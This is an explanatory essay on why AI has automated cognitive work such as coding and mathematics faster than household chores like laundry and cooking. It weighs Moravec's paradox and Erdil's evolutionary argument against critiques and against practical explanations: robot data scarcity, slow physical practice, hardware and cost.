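# Why cognitive work is being automated before physical household labour, and what that implies

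## What is being automated, and how the order can be measured

Automation means using machines to replace human effort at a task. For two centuries it mostly involved physical tasks such as spinning, welding and washing. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models trained on huge collections of text, extended it to writing, programming, office work and mathematics. Household work has changed less. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are common, but people still cook, wipe, fold and tidy by hand.

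At the end of 2026, an AI system can turn a written description of a small program into working code within minutes, but no robot on sale can reliably fold a basket of clean clothes and put them away in an ordinary home. DeGeurin (2026) reported in December, in *Robots are finally folding towels*, that the laundry robots households can buy cost thousands of dollars and are still products for early adopters.

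Broader tests show the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that software agents' accuracy on OSWorld, a set of real computer tasks, rose from about 12% to 66.3% during 2025, within six percentage points of people's. Robots succeeded in 12% of real household tasks. These tests differ in content and pass marks, so the exact size of the gap means little, but it is hard to dispute that software agents are ahead. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the pattern in 1988, observing that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, while nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

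### Cognitive and physical work

Cognitive work is work whose inputs and outputs can pass through a computer, such as writing, coding, analysis and mathematics, regardless of how much thinking it takes. A radiologist who reads a scan on a screen does cognitive work, though most of it is looking. Tracing a leak may take more reasoning, but it does not qualify because the plumber eventually has to do something physical, such as opening a wall.

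Opening the wall takes sensorimotor skill, the ability to perceive the physical world and move in it. This skill includes navigation, which means moving safely from place to place without having to handle objects, and manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by touching them. The research group Epoch AI notes that manipulation covers everything from folding laundry to electrical work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of what robots could do in early 2026, Rivière and Denain (2026) found navigation in commercial use on city streets, in warehouses and under water, while most manipulation remained in the laboratory. They explain that manipulation needs more precision, since a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

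Almost every job or chore mixes different kinds of work. For the weekly shop, somebody decides what the household will eat, checks the cupboards, writes a list, orders or travels, carries bags and puts the food away. A language model can plan the meals and a website can take the order, but a person still puts the food away. The University of Oxford's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated* reports a survey of 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about 17 domestic tasks. The experts expected automation to save the most time on grocery shopping, nearly 60% within ten years, compared with 21% for physical childcare. Shopping probably came top because so much of it is choosing, ordering and travelling, and the estimate doesn't require a robot that can put the food away.

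Paid jobs also mix cognitive and physical work, and nobody has a clean count of the cognitive share. The share of people who work at home is a rough indicator. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), 35% of employed Americans did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked in 2025. That figure includes childminders, who work at home with their hands, and leaves out many people who commute to an office to work at a screen.

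The division between cognitive and physical work appears even within a single robot. When the AI company Anthropic connected language models to robots, the models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that turns high-level commands into coordinated joint movements. So AI can often decide what to do next in a chore without being able to carry out the movements itself.

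### Four measures of the order

Which tasks machines took over first depends on what one counts. Four measures are in common use, and writers often slide between them.

- **Feasibility:** a machine can do the task at a stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it for that.
- **Deployment:** a machine does the task regularly for users outside the laboratory.
- **Cost against a human:** what an acceptable unit of the machine's work costs, compared with the same unit from a person.
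- **Hours saved:** the human time that the machine frees, after subtracting the time people spend minding it, correcting it and doing any new work it brings.

Laundry gives a different answer on each.

Folding laundry scores fairly well on feasibility. Rivière and Denain grade tasks on a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". They put basic laundry folding on the middle step, "validated in lab", above cleaning a kitchen and well above cooking simple meals. Their standard is lenient, however. It lets the robot take ten times as long as a person, requires only that the result satisfy an average person, and excludes shirts that someone must first unbutton. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about twenty times as long as a person would to fold an inside-out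 T-shirt, which fails even the lenient standard. Sunday, a rival company, claims 99% success in homes its robot had never seen, in trials that included inside-out trousers and clothes knocked to the floor mid-fold. As humanoid.guide points out, Sunday ran and reported that evaluation itself. If the claim holds up, folding has moved up the scale since February.

Deployment looks narrower, since robots that fold for paying customers mostly fold towels, which are flat, rectangular and uniform. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing the quality check. DeGeurin describes a robot from the French startup Gobano that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, handling only white towels. Few robots fold laundry in homes. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports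 that Weave Robotics already ships a stationary folding machine, Isaac 0, to homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Morgan (2026) reported in *Forget the LG CLOiD* that its successor, Isaac 1, was still at the pre-order stage in July.

A product can also reach homes before it can do the work alone. The home robot Neo attempts laundry and other chores, sometimes with a person in a virtual-reality headset controlling it remotely. This teleoperation makes it harder to measure how much housework has been automated, because the time the owner saves can include work done by the operator.

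Whether a laundry robot is worth its cost depends heavily on who is paying. Gobano's robot managed 68% of a human worker's throughput. In an 18-hour shift it would do about 12 hours of human work, or one and a half ordinary shifts, so a laundry could save money with a slower machine if the robot and its upkeep cost less than the wages. At home there is usually no wage to save. Isaac 1 costs $7,999 (Ulanoff, 2026, *Maybe robots don't need legs or fingers to do laundry*). American men average 0.07 hours a day on laundry and women 0.26 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*), so a couple at those averages spend about 120 hours a year on it. A robot that did all of that work for five years without repairs would cost roughly $13 for each hour it saved, or about $27 if it only folded and folding is half the job. Some households would pay that,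 but many would not. Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to handle both folding and cleaning with better than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000, which suggests that buyers care more about the range of tasks a robot can do than about its price.

Laundry looks least important when measured by hours saved. The average American aged 15 or over spent 1.99 hours a day on household activities in 2025, of which laundry took only 0.17 hours, or about ten minutes. Fully automating laundry would therefore remove about a twelfth of that time. Preparing food and cleaning up afterwards took 0.71 hours, more than four times as much as laundry, but cooking is on the lowest step of the feasibility scale. Slowness hardly matters by this measure. A robot that needs half an hour for a job that takes a person five minutes still saves those five minutes, provided nobody has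 to watch it.

### Machines that came before AI

Machines took over a great deal of physical work long before any of them could write prose, so the claim that cognitive work is being automated first needs qualifying. The automatic washing machine, which runs through its cycles unattended, reached the American market in 1938. Dishwashers followed the same principle. In car factories, a robot arm follows a script to weld the same joint thousands of times. Most industrial robots still work this way, and Rivière and Denain leave them out of their survey because they do not perceive and decide.

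These older machines succeed because engineers changed the task to suit them. A washing machine tumbles or churns the whole load in a closed drum instead of scrubbing each shirt as a person would. People still handle the garments one after another to sort, load, hang, fold and put them away. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods of many shapes at close to human speed, has a warehouse arranged around it and an area that people stay out of. Family kitchens are not arranged this way. Automation has therefore lagged in the varied handling of objects in places that nobody designed for machines, rather than in physical work generally.

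The older appliances also provide the best evidence on whether automating a chore saves people time. In *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, the historian of technology Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1976) looked at middle-class American women in the decades when electricity, gas stoves and washing machines arrived, and argued that automation mostly did not save them time. If appliances saved time, women in towns, who had more of them, should have done less housework than women on farms. A 1928 study in Oregon found that farm wives did 61 hours a week and wives in towns did 63.4. Just after the Second World War, economists at Bryn Mawr College reported about 60 hours on farms and 80 in large cities.

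Those comparisons are weaker than they look. A farm wife also had farm work, which left fewer hours for the house whatever equipment she owned. Cowan herself warned that the studies defined housework differently and were hard to compare. Her argument depends at least as much on her account of where the time went.

Housewives spent part of this time on work that other people used to do. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of Americans in household service fell from 1,851,000 to 1,411,000 while the number of households grew, so the number of servants per thousand households dropped from about 91 to about 58. General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid because it would not quit, drink or ask for a raise, but the housewife then did the vacuuming. Home washing machines put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business and brought their work back into the house.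 Cowan widened the argument in *More Work for Mother* (1983), which, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary, argues that the new devices mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants.

Higher standards absorbed much of the rest. *Less Work For Mother?*, which presents Cowan's argument in Invention & Technology, includes figures for laundry. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964, and by the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times the weight of clothes that her mother had. The dates don't match exactly, but if both figures are roughly right, the time per kilogram fell by about nine-tenths while the weekly total did not fall. People changed their sheets and underwear more often. Cowan never denied that the effort saved was real; hauling water and scrubbing on a board were miserable work. A household with a folding robot could easily use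 the time it saved to do more washing.

Economists have disputed this. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) argued that the spread of household appliances helped to free women from the home. Its model, which follows the economist Gary Becker, treats a household as a small producer that combines its members' time with equipment and decides whether to adopt new technologies. Such a model can show that cheaper appliances could have freed women's time, but showing that they did requires records of how people spent their days.

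Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked early time diaries to modern surveys. By her estimates, women of prime working age did about six hours a week less household work in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Cowan's claim of no change is therefore too strong for women as a whole. But only a third of the fall came between 1900 and 1965, when the washing machine, the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator spread, which weakens the case that these appliances caused it.

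Some of the disagreement comes from which women are counted in the average. Cowan relied on studies of full-time housewives, whose housework stayed at 50 to 60 hours a week, while wives with full-time jobs did about 35. The share of married women in the labour force rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980. If all of those women had worked full time, that shift alone would have cut the average for all wives by about five hours, with hours in each group unchanged. The main dispute is whether appliances caused the shift. Cowan thought that women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances made it bearable to do housework on top of a job.

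Ramey estimates that American men's work at home rose by 13 hours a week between 1900 and 2005. Housework became more evenly divided between the sexes, and the average time spent on it per person rose slightly, despite the spread of washing machines, vacuum cleaners and microwave ovens.

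## The evolutionary explanation and its critics

Moravec explained his observation in *Mind Children* (1988), arguing that people misjudge difficulty because evolution has made some very hard tasks feel effortless. If he was right, housework was always likely to be automated late. Researchers still rely on his explanation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, uses it to argue that human intelligence is specialised for tasks that once mattered to survival.

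### Old skills and new ones

The puzzle came out of early robotics. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the results were a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves, and the only robots available to move the pieces were complicated and unreliable.

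His explanation has four steps:

1. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently.
2. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had little time to improve it, and people are not very good at it.
3. Almost everyone sees and walks well, so these skills seem easy. Few people play chess well, so chess seems hard.
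4. An engineer has to build every skill from nothing. To match people at seeing, a machine must equal something highly refined, but to match them at chess it need only equal something clumsy.

The last step depends on measuring machines against people. Computers look brilliant at arithmetic partly because humans are so bad at it.

### How much computing a brain does

Moravec tried to put numbers on this, starting with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, multiplied these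 together:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec then scaled the result up to the whole brain. For *Mind Children* he did this by counting neurons, which gave 10¹³ operations a second, but in the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*).

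Moravec estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation matches a computer running at less than one instruction per second. People do better at chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec therefore thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at about one-thirtieth efficiency when it played chess. That inference is shaky. Programmers later wrote chess programs that beat grandmasters on a phone, so the computing power needed to match a player depends on the software as well as on how efficiently the player's brain works.

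It is also unclear whether the retina is a good sample of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange opened by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat, uniform and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His own rough count, based on clusters of neurons in the cortex, came to 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that the error could run either way. Vision is so important that natural selection may have made the retina unusually efficient, but the retina also has to be thin and transparent, which limits its design. The estimate is probably best read as a range covering a factor of a hundred or more.

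Moravec concluded from these numbers that AI mainly lacked computing power. He had held this view since 1976, when he estimated in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems was about a millionfold. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. Hanson later added that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Researchers in other fields believed their programs lacked knowledge, which faster machines would not supply.

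Sufficiently powerful hardware has since become available. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), by the researcher Ege Erdil, estimates that a single H100, a chip Nvidia sells for data centres, has about the raw processing power of a brain. Robots still cannot run a home, so a lack of computing power can't be the whole explanation.

Moravec's own forecasts are also a problem for his theory. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, running at about 10⁹ operations a second, and thought that some of them would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. He expected robots that could also reason about their surroundings in the 2030s. He thought ordinary reasoning programs would keep improving in the meantime but lacked common sense. A program that diagnosed diseases, for example, might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. His theory seems to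 fit what happened, but it led him to expect household robots decades before machines with a broad grasp of everyday life.

### What genes can carry

Moravec's *Mind Children* described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as encoding a billion years of experience. Erdil argued that the genome is too small to store that much information. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons whose strengths change with learning. At one byte each, they would hold 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. At two bits per base pair, the figure would be closer to 750 megabytes, but by either estimate the synapses would hold more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome. Humans also share a good part of their genes with plants. Moravec had noticed the mismatch by 1998.

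Evolution therefore cannot have stored the learned connections directly. Erdil concluded that it shaped the brain's layout, its learning procedure and some basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest. In machine learning terms, evolution produced the network's architecture and training method, and the training happens during childhood.

This allowed him to estimate how much computing that training takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation:

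10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second

Over the first 30 years of life, about a billion seconds, a person's brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in total. Erdil judged that leading AI systems already used at least as much computation and learned from far more data than any person does. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they should have been superhuman at everything. They were not, so he inferred that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks.

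The tasks hardest to automate should be those that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Age alone is not enough, since animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil argues that being good at communication brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it, so selection for it was weak until human culture took off. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too recent.

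The argument about storage is sound, but it leaves open how much skill is inborn. A short computer program can generate a very large structure if it is regular, and a foal walks within hours of birth, before it can have learned much. Genes may therefore carry a good deal of motor skill in compressed form. The inference about algorithms is weaker for housework. Language models have read far more than any person, but robots have had far less experience of handling objects than a child. A shortage of data could explain much of their clumsiness even if their learning methods were as good as ours.

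### Which tasks should come first

Nobody can directly measure how strongly natural selection has acted on a skill, so Erdil suggested a proxy, the gap between the median person and the best performers after the same amount of training. Strong selection over a long period leaves little variation. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks people judge difficulty by this gap, which is why chess looks harder than walking. He therefore expects AI to automate tasks with wider gaps earlier.

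One reader objected that few people could become an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however much they trained. Another replied that such sports are not the old skills Erdil had in mind. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine. But a random person given 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to the best chess players.

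That reply works for walking, but not for surgery or playing the violin, which are recent skills that depend on the hands and vary enormously between people. Going by the proxy, both should be automated fairly early. Erdil expected the work of surgeons, plumbers and car mechanics to be hard to automate because it takes dexterity, so he was judging those jobs by their physical demands rather than by the gap. Cooking also fits the proxy poorly, because cooks surely differ more in skill than people who fold towels, yet cooking is well behind folding on Rivière and Denain's scale. Erdil did say the proxy doesn't always work well and should be one signal among many.

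He expected earlier automation in the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely.

His forecast about mathematics has held up best. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. The rapid rise in agents' scores on computer tasks suggests he was right about software too. His forecast about art was less daring, because image and music generators were already widely used when he made it. Novels would be a better test, since the AI would have to hold a reader's attention for a whole book without human editing.

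There is little evidence on management. Jacob Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, mentions an experiment in which Anthropic had an AI system run an online shop, with mediocre results and some promising signs. But running a small shop is very different from leading a large company. Erdil expected people to keep the senior jobs anyway, for social and legal reasons, and AI to make them more productive.

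AI research has lagged behind the other items on Erdil's list. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who already have an answer may be hard to please. Still, Erdil put AI research in the same group as mathematics, and the gap between typical and outstanding researchers is wide in both. One difference is that a computer can check a proof line by line, but agents have no comparable way to check whether they have answered an open research question well.

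The broad order of automation fits Erdil's forecast, but it also fits the much simpler rule that cognitive work is automated before physical work. His proxy would be more useful if it could predict the order within each group, but so far it hasn't done this very well.

Schaal tried to apply the theory systematically to about 19,000 descriptions of work tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Three language models scored each task on the variation in human performance, the amount of training data, the need for unspoken know-how and the brain's algorithmic advantage. Management, science and engineering scored as most open to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least. This ranking largely repeats the theory, because the models scored only descriptions and nobody measured whether AI could do the tasks. Schaal also concedes that examples in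 the instructions may have influenced the scores for software.

The four scores can at least be compared with an earlier rating of how much language models could speed up each occupation's tasks. With other ratings held constant, the score for human variation had the weakest link to that earlier rating, with a coefficient of 0.18, compared with 0.74 for training data. The comparison proves little because both sides are ratings, but it gives no special support to the evolutionary part of the theory.

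### Whether the pattern is real

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it describes what AI researchers find interesting rather than what is easy for machines.

He sorts tasks into four boxes, by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is, and programmers solve them every day without anyone writing about it. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs, and serious researchers mostly leave them alone. The other two boxes get the attention, because tasks that are easy only for people, such as playing football, make good research challenges, and tasks that are easy only for AI, such as searching the web,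 make good products. Anyone who looks only at those two boxes will see a strong negative relationship between how easy tasks are for people and how easy they are for AI, even if there is none across all tasks.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each box, so that difficulty for people has no relation to difficulty for AI. If researchers overlook 20 of the 25 tasks that are easy for both and 20 of the 25 that are hard for both, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is −0.67 among the remaining 60.

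This is a serious objection to the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between office work and housework. People cook and do laundry because they need food and clean clothes, so these chores belong in the comparison whether or not AI researchers are interested in them. The comparison depends only on a difference between two kinds of everyday work, and there is good evidence for that difference.

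Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. The reasoning programs Moravec admired, such as STRIPS, planned how to stack blocks in a tiny world with fixed rules. They broke down in messier settings, where reasoning depends on common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves count as hard for AI. Narayanan doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. He thinks AI still cannot reason well enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or science. This may be because AI can play millions of chess games and learn at once which it won, but cannot get quick, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments.

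The results up to late 2026 only partly support him. The failed research papers support his view, at least for AI research, but mathematics is harder to explain. Its rules are exact, but proving an old conjecture means choosing among endless possible approaches, and AI systems have done it. These systems also learned much of what they can do from text, without bodies, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning needs a foundation of seeing and moving. That evidence isn't conclusive, because people with bodies wrote the text. The results fit his suggestion about quick verdicts better, since mathematics has them and open-ended research mostly doesn't.

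Moravec had already conceded part of this criticism. In 1991 he grouped common sense with perception and movement, as areas where computers were about a million times less capable than people. Common sense turned out not to belong in that group, because language models have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge while robots still struggle to put away the shopping.

Computer vision is the hardest case for the evolutionary explanation. Sight is ancient, vital to survival and good in almost everyone, so it should have been among the last skills to be automated. People used to cite it as an example of Moravec's paradox. Then, around 2012 and 2013, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects in photographs. Narayanan points out that the main ideas behind this dated from the 1980s, but graphics processors had to become fast enough to run them. Labelling a photograph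 is only part of seeing, but after decades of work, programs could do it well years before they could write fluently or prove hard theorems.

The same episode supports Moravec's claim that vision needed far more computing than researchers had, since it improved sharply once they got it. The age of a skill may be a rough guide to how much computing a machine needs for it, but other things, including the supply of labelled photographs, also affect when machines acquire it. Robots give another reason to doubt a timetable based on age. Animals moved around long before any had hands, yet robots are much better at navigation than at manipulation.

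Narayanan warns that the paradox can give false comfort, because people who believe it may assume that robotics will improve slowly because it is hard, as they might once have assumed about vision. But the jump in vision is a single precedent and can't show that a similar one is coming in robotics. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found mostly steady, broad improvement in text-based work. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on more than 70%. Whether household robots will improve gradually or suddenly is an open question, and the evolutionary argument does little to answer it.

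### What a fair test would look like

Narayanan describes a test that would settle the matter, in which researchers measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the results. The study by Mertens and colleagues comes closest to this. It covers more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET, so the tasks come from real jobs rather than researchers' interests. Experienced workers provided more than 60,000 evaluations. But the study includes only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so it allows no comparison with physical work.

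A fuller test would draw paid tasks at random from O*NET and unpaid ones from time-use surveys, weighted by the hours people spend on them. Ordinary programs and appliances should count as well as AI, because otherwise the test would again leave out tasks that are easy for machines. Robots would have to work in homes and workplaces that nobody had rearranged for them. People with experience of each task would judge the results, where possible without knowing whether a person or a machine had done the work.

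Researchers need more than one measure of how hard a task is for people, because the time it takes, the training a beginner needs and Erdil's gap between median and best performers can give different answers. Researchers should record these measures, and biologists should record their estimates of how old each skill is, before seeing how the machines perform. Otherwise it would be too easy to decide afterwards that whatever machines do badly must be ancient.

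Tasks on which the explanations disagree would be the most informative. Recognising faces is an old skill with plenty of photographs to learn from, so it should be automated late if evolutionary age matters most and early if data does. Piano tuning is a recent skill and people vary widely at it, so it should be automated early by Erdil's proxy, but the delicate handling it requires could delay this. Choosing a good research question requires no handling, but it may take years to find out whether the choice was right, which could also delay automation. Repeating the test every year on the same kinds of task would show which explanation best predicts what machines learn to do next.

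## Data, feedback, hardware and cost as explanations

Four practical differences between office work and housework could also explain the order of automation, and none of them depends on how old a skill is. People had already recorded enormous amounts of text and code, but hardly any robot movements. Computers can check code and proofs millions of times, while a robot has to practise in real time. Robots also need hands, and somebody has to pay for every robot.

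### The robot data gap

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, but nobody had a similar reason to record how a robot's joints move while it folds a shirt. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) observes that people don't post instructions online for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because it is a skill that everyone has but nobody can put into words. The company therefore treats Moravec's paradox as a problem of sparse data.

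The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, put a number on the shortage. He took the text and images that developers use to train large vision-language models and estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view them. A rough check for text alone gives a similar answer, since ten trillion words at 200 words a minute would take about 95,000 years without a break. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate:

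100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data collected per year = 100,000 years

Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, so this estimate is better read as a measure of how slow data collection was than as a forecast. Collection soon sped up. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from Generalist, reported 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, the wait would be about 1,700 years. By August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) had trained its model DYNA-2 on over a million hours of video, or about 114 years.

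The calculation also assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, and that an hour of reading is worth an hour of handling things. Nobody knows whether either is true. People learn to cook with far less practice, so better learning methods could reduce the data robots need, as Erdil's argument about the brain's algorithms implies. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes an early sign of this, a model that folded laundry on a new robot for which the company had no folding data.

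Teleoperation gives exact records of a robot's movements, but every hour of data takes an hour of a trained operator's time, as well as a robot and a staged scene. Even a low-cost station costs about $20,000, according to *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026). The robots also move slowly and often sit idle. In the paper's data, 100 hours of teleoperation contained about 8,000 separate sequences of movement, compared with about 45,000 in 100 hours of first-person video.

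Goldberg did not expect anyone to recover precise finger movements from flat video images in the foreseeable future, even though YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage. Researchers have since made progress with approximate hand positions. Ma and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of first-person video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same robot demonstrations. On tasks missing from those demonstrations, the video-trained copy had about 20% less error when predicting a robot's movements. Adding more video helped on these tasks, but adding more robot recordings barely did. Variety probably explains the difference, because robots mostly collect data at fixed workstations, while people film themselves in many different places. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which measured whether robots completed their tasks, found that both variety and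 the number of hours matter.

The comparison by Ma and colleagues is narrower than their abstract suggests. On a physical robot, they tested the video-trained model only against one without that training, so their evidence that training on video works better than training on robot data comes from comparing prediction errors.

Adding more video also improves performance slowly. According to *ZEGO* (2026), increasing the video from 1,000 to a million hours raised DYNA-2's average score on 14 manipulation tasks from 20% to 53%, with the later robot training held fixed. If each tenfold increase kept adding about 11 points, a score of 97% would take ten billion hours, or more than a million years of footage. Gains could speed up or slow down, but adding video alone looks like an inefficient way to achieve reliability. Dyna Robotics advertised a larger jump, from 20% to between 80% and 90%, but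 topicqueue points out in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that this was for a single manufacturing task.

Combining broad data with a little practice on the task has worked better. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model that learned from half a million hours of recordings made by people wearing sensors. After about one hour of robot data for each task, it averaged a 99% success rate on several simple tasks, such as folding boxes. Models without the broad training averaged 19%. Generalist chose the tasks and says that other tasks fall short of 99%, but the difference is good evidence that a shortage of data was holding robots back.

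Simulation could supply far more data at little cost. Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but is unreliable for manipulation, where friction and tiny deformations matter and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass. This would be part of the reason navigation is ahead of manipulation, which the evolutionary account does not explain well.

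Results from 2026 on training robots in simulation are mixed. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained robots only on simulated demonstrations, and its best model picked up and placed objects on real tables in 79.2% of trials. A rival model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data succeeded in 39.2%. But the *MolmoB0T* robot opened real doors in only two of nine attempts, partly because of faulty hardware. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best simulation-trained model had an average success rate of 25% on four real tasks and hung a mug on a rack once in ten tries. *Zero-HLM* (2026) shows why simulation is still attractive. A humanoid robot did about as well with 100 simulated demonstrations per task as with 100 real ones (43.3% against 46.7%), and 800 simulated demonstrations raised its success rate to 66.7%.

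Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already doing useful work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, calls the cost of such data "basically negative", because the robots do valuable work as they collect it. But working robots record only the tasks they can already do well enough for customers to pay for, and data from sorting parcels does little to help train a robot to clean a bathroom.

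Goldberg proposes making robots reliable with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of geometry and motion, and then extending them to neighbouring tasks. Roboticists disagree about how much conventional engineering they will need. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate at a 2025 conference on whether data would solve robotics, and quotes the view that the field will probably need both data and models.

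The company Generalist said in November 2025 that data no longer limited robotics. A year later, home robots are still unreliable, so either the claim was premature or something else also limits them.

### Practice that a computer can check

Language models first learned by imitation, predicting the next word in text that people had written. Developers then added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can judge the attempts, as it can with proofs or with programs that must pass a set of tests. Nobody has to read the failed attempts, and they do no damage. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* contrasts this with self-driving cars, where each attempt involves driving a car and a mistake can be serious.

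Suppose a model needs a million attempts to learn something. A thousand processors that each test one short program a second would finish in about 17 minutes. A robot practising a one-minute chore would take almost two years, even without pauses for somebody to crumple the shirt or dirty the pan again between attempts. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that a robot improved at plugging in an Ethernet cable with 15 minutes of practice, but the training took two hours because of resets and other overheads. At that ratio, the million attempts at the chore would take about 15 years. A thousand robots could do it in under a week, but someone would have to buy and reset them.

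Copying people more carefully can't easily replace practice, which teaches a robot to recover from its mistakes. Physical Intelligence explains that a robot trained only by imitation makes small mistakes, such as missing a grasp. Each one leaves it in a situation slightly different from those in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

The Ethernet experiment also shows that physical practice can be efficient. By the end, the robot typically finished more than three times as fast as it had before practising, and more than twice as fast as when a person controlled it. A robot that starts with a good general model may therefore need hundreds of attempts rather than a million. But plugging in a cable is unusually well suited to practice, because each attempt is short and success is easy to detect. It is harder to judge whether a bathroom is clean, and a robot that learns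 to handle crockery by trial and error will break some of it.

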